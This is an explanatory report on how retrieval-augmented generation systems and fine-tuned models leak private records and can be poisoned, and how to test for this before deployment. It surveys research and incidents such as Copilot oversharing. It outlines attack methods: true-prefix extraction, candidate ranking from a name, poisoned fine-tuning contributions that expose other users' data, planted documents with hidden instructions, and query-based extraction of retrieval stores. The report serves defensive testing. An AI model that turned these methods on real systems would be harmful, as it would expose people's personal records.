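# Data leakage and document poisoning in retrieval-augmented generation: how they happen and how to test for them before deployment

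## What is a RAG system, and what risks come in with its data?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a way of answering questions in which a computer system looks up documents and a language model writes the answer from them. A research team at Facebook, now Meta, introduced it in 2020. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) attributes its appeal to two weaknesses of language models used alone. Their knowledge goes out of date, and they tend to produce plausible falsehoods where that knowledge runs out. RAG also lets an organisation use a general model on files that the model's developer never saw. The US War Department (2025), as the Defense Department now calls itself, offers such a system to its civilian staff, contractors and troops on its GenAI.mil platform, where the first tool was a version of Google's Gemini with RAG built in.

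The files that make the system useful also create two risks that a language model alone does not have. Private records in the files can appear in its answers, and a document someone has planted among them can change what the system tells other users.

### One question, step by step

Suppose a government agency builds an assistant for its staff and loads it with two sets of files. The first contains policies on leave, travel and conduct, and the second contains personnel records (letters, appraisals and disciplinary notices). An employee asks whether she can take more than twelve weeks of parental leave.

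The system did most of its work long before she typed anything. At intake, the stage at which a system accepts data before users can reach it, software cut each file into chunks, passages that the system indexes and retrieves as units. Mu and colleagues note that a large chunk blurs its main point, while a small one can break the sense of the text. If the leave policy's twelve-week rule lands in one chunk and its exceptions in the next, the assistant may find only the rule. An embedding model then turned each chunk into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that represents its meaning, so similar texts lie close together. The indexed collection of chunks and embeddings is the retrieval store.

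When the question arrives, the same embedding model turns it into numbers too. The retriever looks for the chunks whose numbers are nearest, often by cosine similarity, which treats two embeddings as arrows and measures how nearly they point the same way. It keeps the top *k* chunks, where the builder chooses *k*, say twenty. A reranker, which is a slower model, then scores each of these chunks together with the question and passes on perhaps the best five. Software pastes these into a prompt along with the question and some standing instructions, and the language model writes the answer. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the basic process, without the reranker, as *y* = *F*(*q*, *R*(*q*, *D*), *P*), where *q* is the question, *D* the collection of documents, *R* the retriever, *P* the instructions, *F* the language model and *y* the answer.

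One of the five chunks that reach the model is the leave policy. Another may well be a letter that granted a named colleague sixteen weeks after a difficult birth, because it is about exactly what the employee asked. The similarity score doesn't depend on who is asking. Unless the builder has added a separate permissions check, the colleague's medical history is now in the prompt, and some of it may reach the answer, even though nobody has attacked the system.

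### Weights and store

The agency could also give a model its knowledge through fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller, specialised dataset, such as the personnel office's past correspondence. The records then influence the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its output. An administrator can find a letter in the retrieval store, restrict it to certain readers or remove it, because it is still a passage of text. This isn't possible with a letter used in fine-tuning, because its influence is spread across the weights and mixed with that of everything else, and every user of the model gets the same weights. Privacy researchers worry here about memorization, a model's retention of specific training content beyond what it could infer from general patterns.

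Suppose the colleague asks the agency to delete her letter. To remove it from the model's weights, the agency could take the letter out of the training data and retrain, but *SoK* (2025), a survey of privacy technologies, calls this impractical for large language models because training may take months. If the agency kept the original model, it only needs to repeat the fine-tuning. The alternatives to retraining are called unlearning. Exact methods generally divide the training data into partitions to avoid retraining the whole model. Approximate methods try to reproduce the effect of removal with less computation, but the agency can't be sure how much of the record's influence remains.

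Deleting a record from the store often doesn't erase its embedding from disk. Large stores typically arrange their embeddings in a graph that links each one to its near neighbours. Removing one from the graph is awkward, so the software commonly just marks the record as deleted. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) loaded 5,000 Wikipedia records into ChromaDB, a widely used vector database, and deleted 500 through its normal interface. Queries no longer returned the 500, but the index file still held all of them, practically unchanged. The index type they tested in FAISS, a search library, has no working delete function. For a third product, Weaviate, they could only infer that the embeddings persisted, because disk use rose from 52.5 to 55.4 megabytes after the deletion.

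A trained inversion model can partly turn the numbers in an embedding back into text. On 98 short biographies of living people, Chakraborttii and colleagues recovered 25.5% of the personal names and 46.4% of the places from deleted embeddings. Most of the original wording was lost, and the method recovered almost nothing from a set of real intensive-care notes, so the result depends heavily on how well the inversion model suits the text. When they encrypted the embeddings and destroyed the key on deletion, recovery fell to zero. This protection works only if the key is erased, and an ordinary database deletion can leave it readable on disk.

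The index is only one of several copies. Backups keep old versions of it. *SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 72 papers on privacy in RAG, adds conversation histories, cached answers and logs, any of which may still hold a sentence from the letter after the letter is deleted.

### Who could cause harm

*A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Nouyep, Salva and Puys, 2026) locates the danger at two trust boundaries, points where content passes into a part of the system that treats it as reliable. Outside documents cross the first when they enter the store, where they stay until someone removes them. Retrieved chunks cross the second when they join the prompt. The paper catalogues 38 attacks from 43 publications. Of these, 16 enter through documents, and 14 of those are poisoning attacks, in which an attacker adds a poisoned document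 to the store to change the system's answers or behaviour. These counts cover only attacks that researchers have written about, and a single coder sorted them, so they are weak evidence of how often such attacks happen. They are still a good reason for testers to give document intake much of their attention.

For the staff assistant, four kinds of people matter.

| Who | Data coming out | Planted content going in |
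|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | Stumbles on a colleague's letter, or words questions so as to draw letters out | Little scope, unless the system stores uploads or past conversations |
| Outsider who can publish or send a document | No direct view of the answers, though instructions hidden in the document may cause a disclosure | Sends a job application that the personnel office files, or edits a web page that the system indexes |
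| Insider | Reads files directly, loosens permissions, or steers retrieval towards chosen chunks | Edits a policy or adds a false one |
| Holder of a copy of the index | Recovers live and deleted records offline, leaving no trace in the query log | None, since changes to a copy do not reach the original |

An ordinary user poses a risk mainly because the assistant can read more than she can. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program with wide permissions that acts for someone who lacks them. Tran and colleagues cite a 2024 demonstration on Microsoft Copilot for Microsoft 365, in which a RAG workflow exposed content from a confidential document that was supposedly gone. Insiders deserve more attention than they have had. Bodea and colleagues found that most proposed protections against leaks from the document collection address what end users might see, and far fewer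 address employees who can open or edit everything.

The outsider doesn't need an account to poison the system. Their document only has to get in, be retrieved for the right question and sway the answer. Nouyep and colleagues therefore sort systems by whether their documents come from internal sources, authenticated contributors or the open internet. They mark four poisoning risks as reduced when every source is internal. Some risk remains for the agency because its "internal" files include a good deal of incoming post.

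*RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) offers a more formal scheme. It separates observers, who see only questions and answers, from insiders, who can inspect the model, the retriever or the embeddings. It then divides each group by whether they already know some of the data. This second division matters for testing because a former employee who remembers how the agency words its letters can ask much more precise questions than a stranger. The scheme has no category, though, for attackers who can add documents, which poisoning requires.

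### "Unclassified" does not mean "public"

Personal data is information about an identifiable person. Much of the technical literature uses the term "personally identifiable information", or PII, which the National Archives' *CUI Category* entry on privacy information defines as information that can distinguish or trace someone's identity, alone or combined with other linkable information. Identification through combined information is easy to overlook. Even if the name is removed from the letter about sixteen weeks' leave, anyone who knows that only one person in the office was away that long can work out who the letter is about.

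Unclassified data is government information that is not secret but may still be restricted. The United States officially calls the restricted part controlled unclassified information (CUI). The National Archives' *About Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* describes it as unclassified information that requires safeguards or limits on its distribution under law, regulation or government-wide policy. Personnel records are one category of CUI, listed with the marking PERS on the National Archives' *CUI Category* page. So the agency's personnel files could all be unclassified and still be closed to most of its staff.

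Under the National Archives' *CUI Glossary*, controlled unclassified information becomes public only through the originating agency's official release process, and disclosure in response to a freedom-of-information request does not automatically count. The glossary defines "re-use" of this information to include restating or paraphrasing it in a new document, so a RAG assistant's summary of a controlled letter is probably still controlled. It uses the term "uncontrolled unclassified information" for other unclassified information, which agencies must still handle under federal information-security law.

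According to the War Department, GenAI.mil is certified for controlled unclassified information. That certification concerns whether the platform may hold such material. It doesn't settle which employee may see which record, which is what the staff assistant described above got wrong. Unlabelled data is a further problem because nobody has recorded how sensitive it is, so a permission check has no basis for restricting access to it.

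### What a test can look for

Extraction means getting a system to output the content of a training record or a stored document, as when the assistant prints the colleague's letter. Membership inference means deciding whether a known record was in a training set or retrieval store. For example, someone who already has a copy of a disciplinary notice might work out from the assistant's answers that the store contains it too. Membership inference can do harm even when no text leaks. If a store holds only open disciplinary cases, confirming that a record is in it reveals that the case is open.

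Arzanipour and colleagues define extraction and membership inference for RAG. Extraction has occurred when a sensitive passage appears in the answer or, on a looser standard, when the answer's similarity to a retrieved document reaches a set threshold. They define membership inference as a game in which a referee flips a coin to decide whether to pick a document from inside or outside the store. The attacker submits a question, receives the answer and the document, and guesses whether the document came from the store. Membership is private if no attacker with realistic computing power can guess correctly noticeably more than half the time.

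Two rates describe such guesses, as they do any yes-or-no test. The true positive rate is the share of real cases that the test catches, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags. In the coin game, the attacker's chance of winning is ½ + (true positive rate − false positive rate) / 2. An attacker who identifies 2% of the stored documents and never wrongly flags one from outside therefore wins 51% of the time. A single average like this can hide a serious leak, because it is close to the 50% expected from guessing even though the attacker is right every time about the people in the 2%.

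The rates can mislead in the other direction when real cases are rare. If 20 of 10,000 incoming documents are poisoned, a detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% catches 18 of them but also flags about 100 harmless documents. A reviewer who opens a flagged file will usually find nothing wrong with it.

"Canary" has three meanings in the literature. It can be an artificial record that testers plant in training data to see whether the model later reproduces it or ranks it suspiciously high, which they may score in bits as the canary's exposure. It can also be a marker in the text of a retrieval store, which shows that the system used that text if the marker appears in an answer. Finally, it can be a fixed string put on a web page, often one with test questions, to request that AI developers leave the page out of their training data. This works only if developers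 look for the string and honour the request.

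## How does a fine-tuned model come to reveal its training records?

Fine-tuning makes a model better at predicting what comes next in an organisation's documents. When someone prompts it with the text that preceded a record, it can reveal the record by reproducing it as the continuation.

Language models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and training consists of predicting each token from those before it. For a text of *T* tokens, the training software computes a loss,

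*L* = −(1/*T*) Σ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁),

and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. Suppose the agency fine-tunes a model on its personnel letters, and one of them grants sixteen weeks' leave to a Ms Okafor. Before training, the model might give "Okafor" a probability of one in ten thousand at that point in the letter, which adds 9.2 to the sum. If several passes over the letter raise the probability to 60%, the name adds only 0.5. The procedure has no way to separate the general lesson (how leave letters are worded) from the particular fact (who got the leave), because learning either one lowers the loss.

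*How LoRA Remembers?* (2026) uses this fall in loss to measure memorization. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of extra ones. In the paper's tests, the model receives a question but not the answer, so the answer can only be stored in the change to the weights.

Where a name appears in the training example also matters. Many fine-tuning sets consist of requests and responses, and the software usually computes the loss only on the response. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, point out that training therefore pushes the model directly towards producing a name in the response, while a name in the request has only an indirect influence. The number of passes over the data matters as well. In *Data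 Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), models trained for 16 passes predicted the tokens in their training set almost perfectly, whether it held 200 examples or 3,200. Repetition also improved their reasoning, so a builder who cares only about performance has good reason to make many passes.

### The true-prefix test

The standard way to extract a record is to prompt the model with the true prefix, the exact words that came just before the secret in the training text. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) defines a personal detail *s* of *N* tokens as extractable from a prefix *c* if *s* is the most probable of all possible *N*-token continuations of *c*. Checking every continuation is infeasible, so testers generally use greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token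 at each step. The attacker needs to know the prefix. If the record is a letter, a copy with the names blacked out would supply it, and so might another form letter from the same agency, since they all begin in much the same way.

In 2019, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues measured memorization with canaries and the exposure score. In 2021, Carlini's group recovered real training passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and found that a model could memorize a text that appeared only once in its training data. *CTIGuardian* (Batan Arachchige, Vatsalan and colleagues, 2025) recounts that short prefixes were enough to trigger word-for-word completions.

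In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) measured how much text a model memorizes in a single pass of fine-tuning. They fine-tuned small models on a million sequences at a time, supplied the first 50 tokens of each sequence and checked whether the model reproduced the next 50 exactly. They excluded sequences the model could already complete before fine-tuning. Pythia 1.4B, an openly documented research model, memorized 0.015% of ordinary web text and 4.6% of a collection of emails from the energy company Enron.

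The memorized sequences differed from the rest in two ways. Most were easy to learn, meaning that a single training step on the sequence sharply reduced its loss. They also shared much more wording with other fine-tuning texts. Among mathematical texts that the model learned quickly, the memorized ones had a median of about 4,700 eight-token overlaps with the rest of the fine-tuning data, compared with 35 for the others. For the agency, this suggests that the model is most likely to reproduce standard paragraphs word for word. The standard wording isn't sensitive, but the model could also reveal a name that appears within it.

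### Names in hospital records

Szep and colleagues tested this on tasks that didn't require the model to learn the names. They fine-tuned models on three datasets with personal data in the inputs but not in the outputs the models were learning to produce. One was a set of about 30,000 synthetic financial documents in seven languages, which the model sorted into 52 classes. The other two came from the orthopaedics department of the Technical University of Munich's hospital. The model had to extract five fields from 2,553 pathology reports and write the plan for follow-up care from 26,306 discharge summaries. The main model was Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, which has about a billion parameters, and training ran for 10 to 25 passes through the data.

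For each name, the researchers supplied the preceding 50 tokens and let the model write up to 25 more. They first used greedy decoding, then sampling, which picks each token at random in proportion to its probability, with 32 attempts per prefix. Sampling can find names that greedy decoding misses. A name with a 5% chance of appearing on each attempt will appear at least once in 32 attempts about 81% of the time. An "enhanced" version of the test added the first letter of the name to the prefix. A looser count included any name in the dataset, even one that belonged to a different patient.

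On the discharge summaries, the plain greedy test recovered one name from the fine-tuned model and one from the base model (the same model before fine-tuning). On the pathology reports, it recovered none from either. The enhanced test on the discharge summaries recovered 25 names from the base model and 91 from the fine-tuned model.

That 91 comes from a single training run. When the researchers repeated the training with four other random seeds, they got between 29 and 36, and the average over all five runs is 45.6. The count also includes repeated names. The base model and the run that gave 91 each produced only 15 distinct names.

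Szep and colleagues ran the same enhanced test on larger models and on other model families:

| Model | Names recovered before fine-tuning (distinct) | Names recovered after fine-tuning (distinct) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 16 (9) | 21 (12) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25 (15) | 91 (15) |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 15 (12) | 47 (19) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40 (22) | 57 (25) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 38 (24) | 24 (15) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83 (41) | 48 (29) |
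| Gemma 3 12B | 90 (44) | 70 (36) |

The four smallest models produced more correct names after fine-tuning, and the three largest produced fewer. Llama 3.1 8B produced 83 correct names before it was fine-tuned on discharge summaries and 48 afterward. Someone who tested only the fine-tuned model would attribute the 48 names to leakage from fine-tuning.

### Why a leakage figure needs a baseline

The hospital kept these records inside its own systems, so the base models almost certainly never saw them in training, yet they still got names right. A common surname is a decent guess when a model has the name's first letter and the text of a German medical letter, and the prefix may also contain a clue.

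Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, measured how much such clues matter. They tested email addresses and phone numbers on models whose entire training text is public, and scored each prompt by the longest run of characters it shared with the answer, as a fraction of the answer's length. For the largest model, the average score was 0.90 when it recovered the email address and 0.50 when it didn't. The gap was wider for phone numbers, 0.85 against 0.18, often because the prompt contained a fax number that differed by a digit or two. When the researchers kept only prompts with little overlap, recovery fell to nearly zero in all 32 languages. These models had not been fine-tuned on private files, so the result does not rule out memorization in models that have. But it shows that a tester may have to discount many correct answers because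 the prompt contained most of the answer.

Llama 3.2 1B output 3,601 names from a dataset of synthetic financial documents after being fine-tuned on it, but the base model output 3,402. The dataset contains many common names, such as John Doe, which a model can produce without being trained on the records.

Batan Arachchige and colleagues report no such baseline. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on two sets of cyber-threat reports and recovered between 12% and 22% of the sensitive items in each category, including about 19% of the port numbers. Port numbers identify services on a computer, and port 80 is the usual one for web traffic, so a model could name it without having memorized the reports. Some of the leakage is probably real, but these figures cannot show how much.

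Results from stronger attacks also need to be compared with the base model's. Szep and colleagues found that presenting the task to the fine-tuned model as data recovery raised the number of distinct names from 1,334 to 17,725 on the looser count. They conclude that the plain true-prefix test gives only a lower bound on memorization. But the same change raised the base model's total from 719 to 17,282, so nearly all of the increase occurs without training on the records.

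A falling count of names can also mislead, by understating how much the model has memorized. The discharge-summary task used placeholders for names in its training outputs, and the fine-tuned model became much more likely to write placeholders itself. As a result, it guesses fewer names correctly by chance, but it may also leave out names it has memorized. A tester therefore learns more by comparing the two models record by record, looking for names that only the fine-tuned one produces, than by comparing their totals.

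### Does repetition make a name leak?

Szep and colleagues found that the number of times a name appeared in the discharge summaries was only weakly related to the number of times they extracted it. The fitted line has a slope of 0.047, or about one more extraction for every 21 extra appearances. Its R² is 0.237, so frequency accounts for less than a quarter of the variation. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, but the researchers extracted them only when they trained with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) about ten times higher.

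Canary experiments suggest the opposite. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) planted 50 artificial records in the training data and varied the number of copies. Extraction from one model rose from zero with one copy of each record to 98% with fifty.

I think these results are compatible. Noor and colleagues changed only the number of copies, and they trained the model to output the private value when asked for it. In the hospital data, names appeared only in the inputs, and frequent names differed from rare ones in many other ways, such as their place on the page. Repetition does cause memorization, but an agency can't rank its staff by risk just from how often each name occurs.

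### Starting from nothing but a name

An attacker who has a true prefix already knows a lot. Furukawa and Oprea asked what an attacker who knows much less could recover about a particular person. They took real medical and legal questions from Reddit, gave the people who asked them invented names, birth dates, email addresses and cities, and added exchanges in which an assistant used these details, for instance to draft an email to a doctor. The personal data therefore appeared in the responses, which the model is directly trained to produce.

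Their attack, COVA, uses the model's token probabilities to build a list of complete candidate answers. For cities and birth dates it then reorders the list by the difference

log *p*(candidate | prompt about this person) − log *p*(candidate | general prompt),

which pushes down answers that the model favours for everybody. New York might be a likely city for anyone, so it tells the attacker little.

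When an attacker had only a person's name, the correct email address was among the fine-tuned model's top fifty candidates for 15.9% of the people in the medical data, compared with 7.9% for the base model, Qwen2.5-7B. For cities, the figures were 15.7% and 11.1%. An attacker who had the person's whole record with the personal data removed did better, finding the city 22.6% of the time, compared with a baseline of 8.0%. Birth dates hardly leaked. Listing the correct value among fifty candidates falls short of disclosing it, but an attacker can narrow down a list of email addresses by other means.

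Furukawa and Oprea also found that bigger models leaked more. Fine-tuning lowered the share of email addresses in the top five by 0.6 percentage points for a model with 3 billion parameters, but raised it by 4.8 points for one with 7 billion and 13.8 points for one with 14 billion. The hospital data showed the opposite pattern. The difference may be due to where the personal data was placed or to the training method, since Furukawa and Oprea updated all the weights and Szep and colleagues updated only a small added set. Fine-tuning also increased leakage in Gemini-2.5-Flash, a commercial model available only through Google's programming interface, where the top-fifty rate for email addresses rose from 5.5% to 13.2%.

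### Later fine-tuning can bring a record back

A model that has stopped revealing a training record may still be easier to steer back to that record than a model never trained on it. In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models on pairs of names and email addresses from the Enron collection, then on unrelated Wikipedia text, which made the addresses harder to elicit. After the Wikipedia training, GPT-2 Medium still gave the right address for 42 of 100 target people.

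The researchers then had the model generate its own answers to questions about email addresses and fine-tuned it on the 50 it rated most probable, without supplying any real addresses. The model now got 63 of the 100 right. To check that it hadn't just become better at guessing how Enron addresses look, they applied the same change in weights to a matching model that had never trained on the targets. That model got 13 right both before and after the change, so the gain depended on the first model's earlier training. The gain didn't require the targets' names either. When the fine-tuning questions were about entirely different people, the first model still got 57 right.

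Across six models, the gain ranged from 6 to 21 percentage points. All six were small, with 0.1 to 4 billion parameters, and names and work addresses follow patterns that most private facts do not. Recovery was much weaker for random pairings. It also almost vanished after explicit unlearning, in which the researchers trained the model against the specific answers. The score rose only from 71.0% to 71.3% under a moderate setting and stayed at 32.0% under a stronger one. This offers limited reassurance, because the moderate setting left 71% of the addresses available to anyone who asked.

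*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports a similar effect in a much larger model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, fine-tuned on published books. After fine-tuning, the share of a test book's words that the model reproduced in matching runs of five or more rose by a factor of between 2.5 and more than 15. In many of the experiments, the fine-tuning texts were all by Haruki Murakami and the test books were by other authors, so the fine-tuning had not supplied the passages. Although published novels appear in far more places than a personnel letter does, an agency that tests a model and then lets another office fine-tune it further should test it again.

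### Contributors who expose other people's data

Organisations often fine-tune models on material from many contributors, including conversations with an earlier chatbot. A contributor can add examples that make the model leak other people's records. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, added 50 poisoned examples to 5,040 ordinary ones. Each poisoned example paired a request for a question on some topic with a question the attacker had written, so the model learned to answer such requests with questions like those in its training set. The attacker could then request questions on other topics and collect ones that other contributors had written.

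Poisoning raised the share of other people's questions that the model reproduced nearly word for word from 2.38% to 8.84% for Qwen2.5-14B on a mathematics dataset, and from 1.90% to 5.85% for Llama-3.1-8B on a mixture of mathematics and coding. The attacker needed only the model's ordinary text output. None of this was personal data. The main experiments computed the loss on requests as well as responses. With the loss on responses alone, fewer questions leaked, but poisoning still increased the leakage in most cases.

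Screening the contributions did little good. The poisoned examples looked like ordinary exercises. In a test with 100 poisoned examples, the best filter caught 39%, and nearly two thirds of the examples it flagged were harmless.

### Remedies and their costs

Leakage is easiest to reduce before training. Removing duplicates takes away one known cause of memorization, but ordinary deduplication looks for copies of a text, so it would miss a home address repeated in five differently worded letters. Some repetition is also useful. Batan Arachchige and colleagues argue that removing every repeated port number or software version would make their data unfit for its purpose.

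Borkar and colleagues instead removed the sequences that a classifier predicted the model would memorize. The classifier is trained on one earlier fine-tuning run and can then score new data before the new model is trained. Removing the 10% of sequences with the highest predicted risk eliminated nearly all memorization of web text, books and mathematics. Memorization fell from 3.72% to 1.87% for computer code and from 4.87% to 2.90% for chatbot conversations. Removing a random 10% made little difference. Performance fell by at most 1.7 percentage points on any of five standard benchmarks. The method worked least well on conversations, which are probably the closest of these data types to an agency's correspondence.

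Furukawa and Oprea tried removing the personal data itself from the training records with Presidio, Microsoft's open-source tool for finding and masking such data. Presidio missed nearly half of the mentions of locations and masked some medication quantities as birth dates. General measures of the model's quality fell only slightly, but the model learned to write placeholders in its own answers. In tasks that legitimately called for a user's details, such as editing an email, only 64% of its medical answers and 85% of its legal answers were free of placeholders, compared with 100% without the masking.

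Differential privacy acts during training. It limits how much the result can depend on any one record. For any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one record, and any set *S* of possible results, a training procedure *M* must satisfy

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε · Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ,

where a smaller ε means stronger protection and δ is a small allowance for failure. In practice the software caps each example's influence on an update, which is called clipping, and then adds random noise.

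With ε = 5, Noor and colleagues extracted none of their planted records in 9,600 attempts across four models with one or two billion parameters. But accuracy dropped sharply on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Llama-3.2-1B fell from 79% to 47%, and VaultGemma-1B fell from 54% to 32%, about the same as guessing at random among the three possible answers. Clipping without noise barely reduced accuracy, but it did not reliably prevent extraction. For one model, it raised the extraction of records with fifty copies from 62% to 83%.

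The guarantee is also weaker than the zero suggests, because it covers each record separately and a person may appear in many. For someone with ten letters in the training set, the effective ε is ten times as large, and at fifty copies the guarantee is practically meaningless. Noor and colleagues observed their zero at fifty copies in an experiment, and the mathematics didn't guarantee it. Szep and colleagues point out that differential privacy can hide who contributed a record without hiding whom the record is about.

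Unlearning and preference training are two further remedies that can be applied after fine-tuning. Unlearning trains the model to give less probability to specified details, so somebody has to list them. Preference training uses pairs of texts, one with personal data and one with the data masked, to train the model to favour the masked version. Szep and colleagues compared both with differential privacy on the discharge summaries, using the enhanced test. The task score measures how closely the model's follow-up plans match the doctors' plans, with a maximum of 1. The figures for the fine-tuned 1B models are averages over three to five runs, and the rest come from single runs.

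| Method | Llama 3.2 1B: names recovered | Llama 3.2 1B: task score | Llama 3.1 8B: names recovered | Llama 3.1 8B: task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 25 | 0.52 | 83 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 45.6 | 0.72 | 48 | 0.74 |
| Differential privacy (ε = 6) | 27.3 | 0.70 | 50 | 0.72 |
| Unlearning | 29.0 | 0.70 | 51 | 0.64 |
| Preference training | 31.0 | 0.72 | 3 | 0.70 |

On the small model, differential privacy appears to cut leakage by 40%, but much of that reduction comes from the one unusual run with 91 names. Without that run, ordinary fine-tuning averages about 34 names. The base model's count is already 25, so any remedy had only about nine names to remove. A fourth method, which mixed unlearning into the fine-tuning itself, raised the count to 6,841 in the one run reported.

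Preference training on the larger model gives the most striking result, a drop from 48 names to 3. But the base model produced 83 names without having seen the records, so if preference training had only erased what fine-tuning added, the count should have stayed near 83. A count of 3 suggests that the model has learned to avoid writing names at all, including names it could guess. This is useful protection against ordinary users, but weaker evidence that the records are no longer stored in the weights. The GPT-4o result also gives some reason to doubt that this avoidance would survive further fine-tuning.

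Batan Arachchige and colleagues use a second language model to refuse intrusive questions and redact sensitive details from the first model's answers, without changing the first model's weights. This avoids retraining and works even when the organisation can't change the model. It offers no protection against someone with a copy of the weights, who can run the model without the filter.

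## How can a retrieval store give up its documents?

Unlike a fine-tuned model, which can only repeat documents it has memorized, a RAG system can repeat any document the retriever finds, because the text is in the prompt while the model writes its answer. Whether a store leaks therefore depends first on which chunks reach the prompt, and in everyday use, permissions determine which ones do.

### Leaks that need no attack

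The simplest failure happens when documents are added to the store. The software that adds them usually runs under an account that can read every file. Unless its builder has made it also copy the list of people who may open each file, the chunks enter the index with no access restrictions. The assistant will then quote from the personnel folder to anyone who asks about leave, including people who can't open the folder themselves.

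Even when software copies file permissions into the index, the copies can be out of date. Suppose the index refreshes its permissions every Sunday night, and a manager moves to another division on a Monday. The file system immediately blocks her from opening her old team's appraisals, but the assistant can keep quoting them to her until the next refresh.

An assistant that checks current permissions perfectly will still leak documents if those permissions are too broad. Microsoft 365 Copilot shows users only what they already have permission to view, yet Microsoft calls oversharing one of the most common risks in deploying it. Microsoft gives the example of an employee who asks about the organisation's structure and gets details of a confidential reorganisation. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) lists the usual causes as sites open to the whole company,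 public links, and groups whose access nobody has reviewed in years.

These permissions were just as loose before the assistant arrived. Michael Bargury, co-founder of Zenity, a company that polices AI agents for businesses, told John that permission systems relied on friction, because a curious employee would get bored after opening enough dull folders. An AI agent doesn't get bored. Bargury says he has seen many cases of agents showing employees material they should not have had, though he names none. The layoff plan in John's headline comes from a comedy sketch. Poireault (2026), in *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools*, reports a study by the software company Syskit in which only 43% of organisations with AI agents in Microsoft 365 had completed a permission review. Zenity and Syskit both have a commercial interest in the problem, but Microsoft's account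 agrees with theirs, and Microsoft has no obvious reason to exaggerate it.

Many organisations add a second check based on sensitivity labels, such as a rule that keeps anything marked "Confidential" away from the assistant. Even when the software works perfectly, this rule lets through unlabelled personal data, such as a scanned medical certificate in a folder called "Misc 2019". Automatic scanners can find some of these files, but they miss a good deal, as Furukawa and Oprea found with Presidio. A scanner can miss a sentence such as "she'll be back when the chemotherapy ends" because it contains nothing that looks like an identifier.

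Label rules can also fail. On 21 January 2026, customers began reporting that Copilot Chat was summarizing emails that such a rule should have excluded. Microsoft's service advisory, quoted in Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), blamed a code error that affected the Sent Items and Drafts folders and apparently no others. Microsoft was still rolling out the fix on 10 February. According to its statement in ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, nobody had gained access to information they weren't already authorized to see, because the user had written the emails. The damage was therefore probably small. But Sent Items is one of the first places a tester might look, because every confidential email that somebody sends ends up there.

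After the fix arrived, a writer at Office365ITPros sent a labelled message about an invented project and asked Copilot Chat about it. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content. That reply is harmless when the person asking wrote the message, but anyone else who got it would learn that the confidential project exists, which is all a membership inference attack is meant to reveal.

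### Files that outlive their deletion

After a file's owner deletes it, its chunks can stay in the store until the next synchronisation, and embeddings, logs and cached answers may last much longer. The best documented case in a production assistant involves a search engine's cache. In February 2025, Lasso (2025), a company that sells security for generative AI, announced that Microsoft Copilot could bring up material from private repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. Bing, Microsoft's search engine, had kept copies of the pages, presumably from when they were public.

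Lasso extracted 20,580 repositories from 16,290 organisations, including Microsoft and Google, through the cache, according to its research post, which the AI Incident Database reproduces. The repositories contained more than 300 tokens, keys and other secrets. Because Lasso did the extraction itself, the count measures what was available rather than what other people took. Microsoft classified the issue as low severity. Lasso sensibly advised the affected organisations to replace any compromised keys, which is often easier than finding every leaked copy, but a leaked medical letter can't be replaced in this way.

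### Harmless items that become sensitive together

Some disclosures come from files that everyone is allowed to read. Suppose the agency has 1,200 employees and publishes comments from a staff survey without names. One comment, about a bullying manager, comes from a woman over 55 who works part-time in the Denver office. If half the staff are women, a sixth are over 55, a tenth work part-time and a twentieth are in Denver, and these traits are independent, the expected number of people who fit is

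1,200 × ½ × ⅙ × ⅒ × ¹⁄₂₀ = 0.5.

The comment clearly fits one person, and it probably doesn't fit anybody else. The staff directory supplies her name.

A determined colleague could have worked this out by hand, but a RAG system makes it much easier because the retriever puts chunks from different files in one prompt for the model to combine. Each chunk correctly passes the permission check, which is applied to one chunk at a time. No permission has been set for the combination, and there are far too many possible combinations to set one for each. The agency can keep certain collections in separate stores so that their chunks never appear in the same prompt, but it would have to foresee which collections are dangerous together.

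### Extraction by query

An attacker can extract the store's contents using only the chat window. Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, divide each attacking query into two parts: information that steers the retriever towards certain chunks, and a command that gets the model to reproduce whatever is retrieved. An attacker who can also plant documents may hide instructions in them that cause a leak.

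An attack has to retrieve many different documents and get the model to copy their text, and it can fail at either step. If the attacker keeps asking about parental leave, the store will return the same few letters each time, even if the model copies them in full. If the questions cover the whole store but the model only ever answers in a short sentence of its own, the attacker sees little of the original text. Simple attacks work through a fixed list of questions, while adaptive ones use earlier answers to choose the next question.

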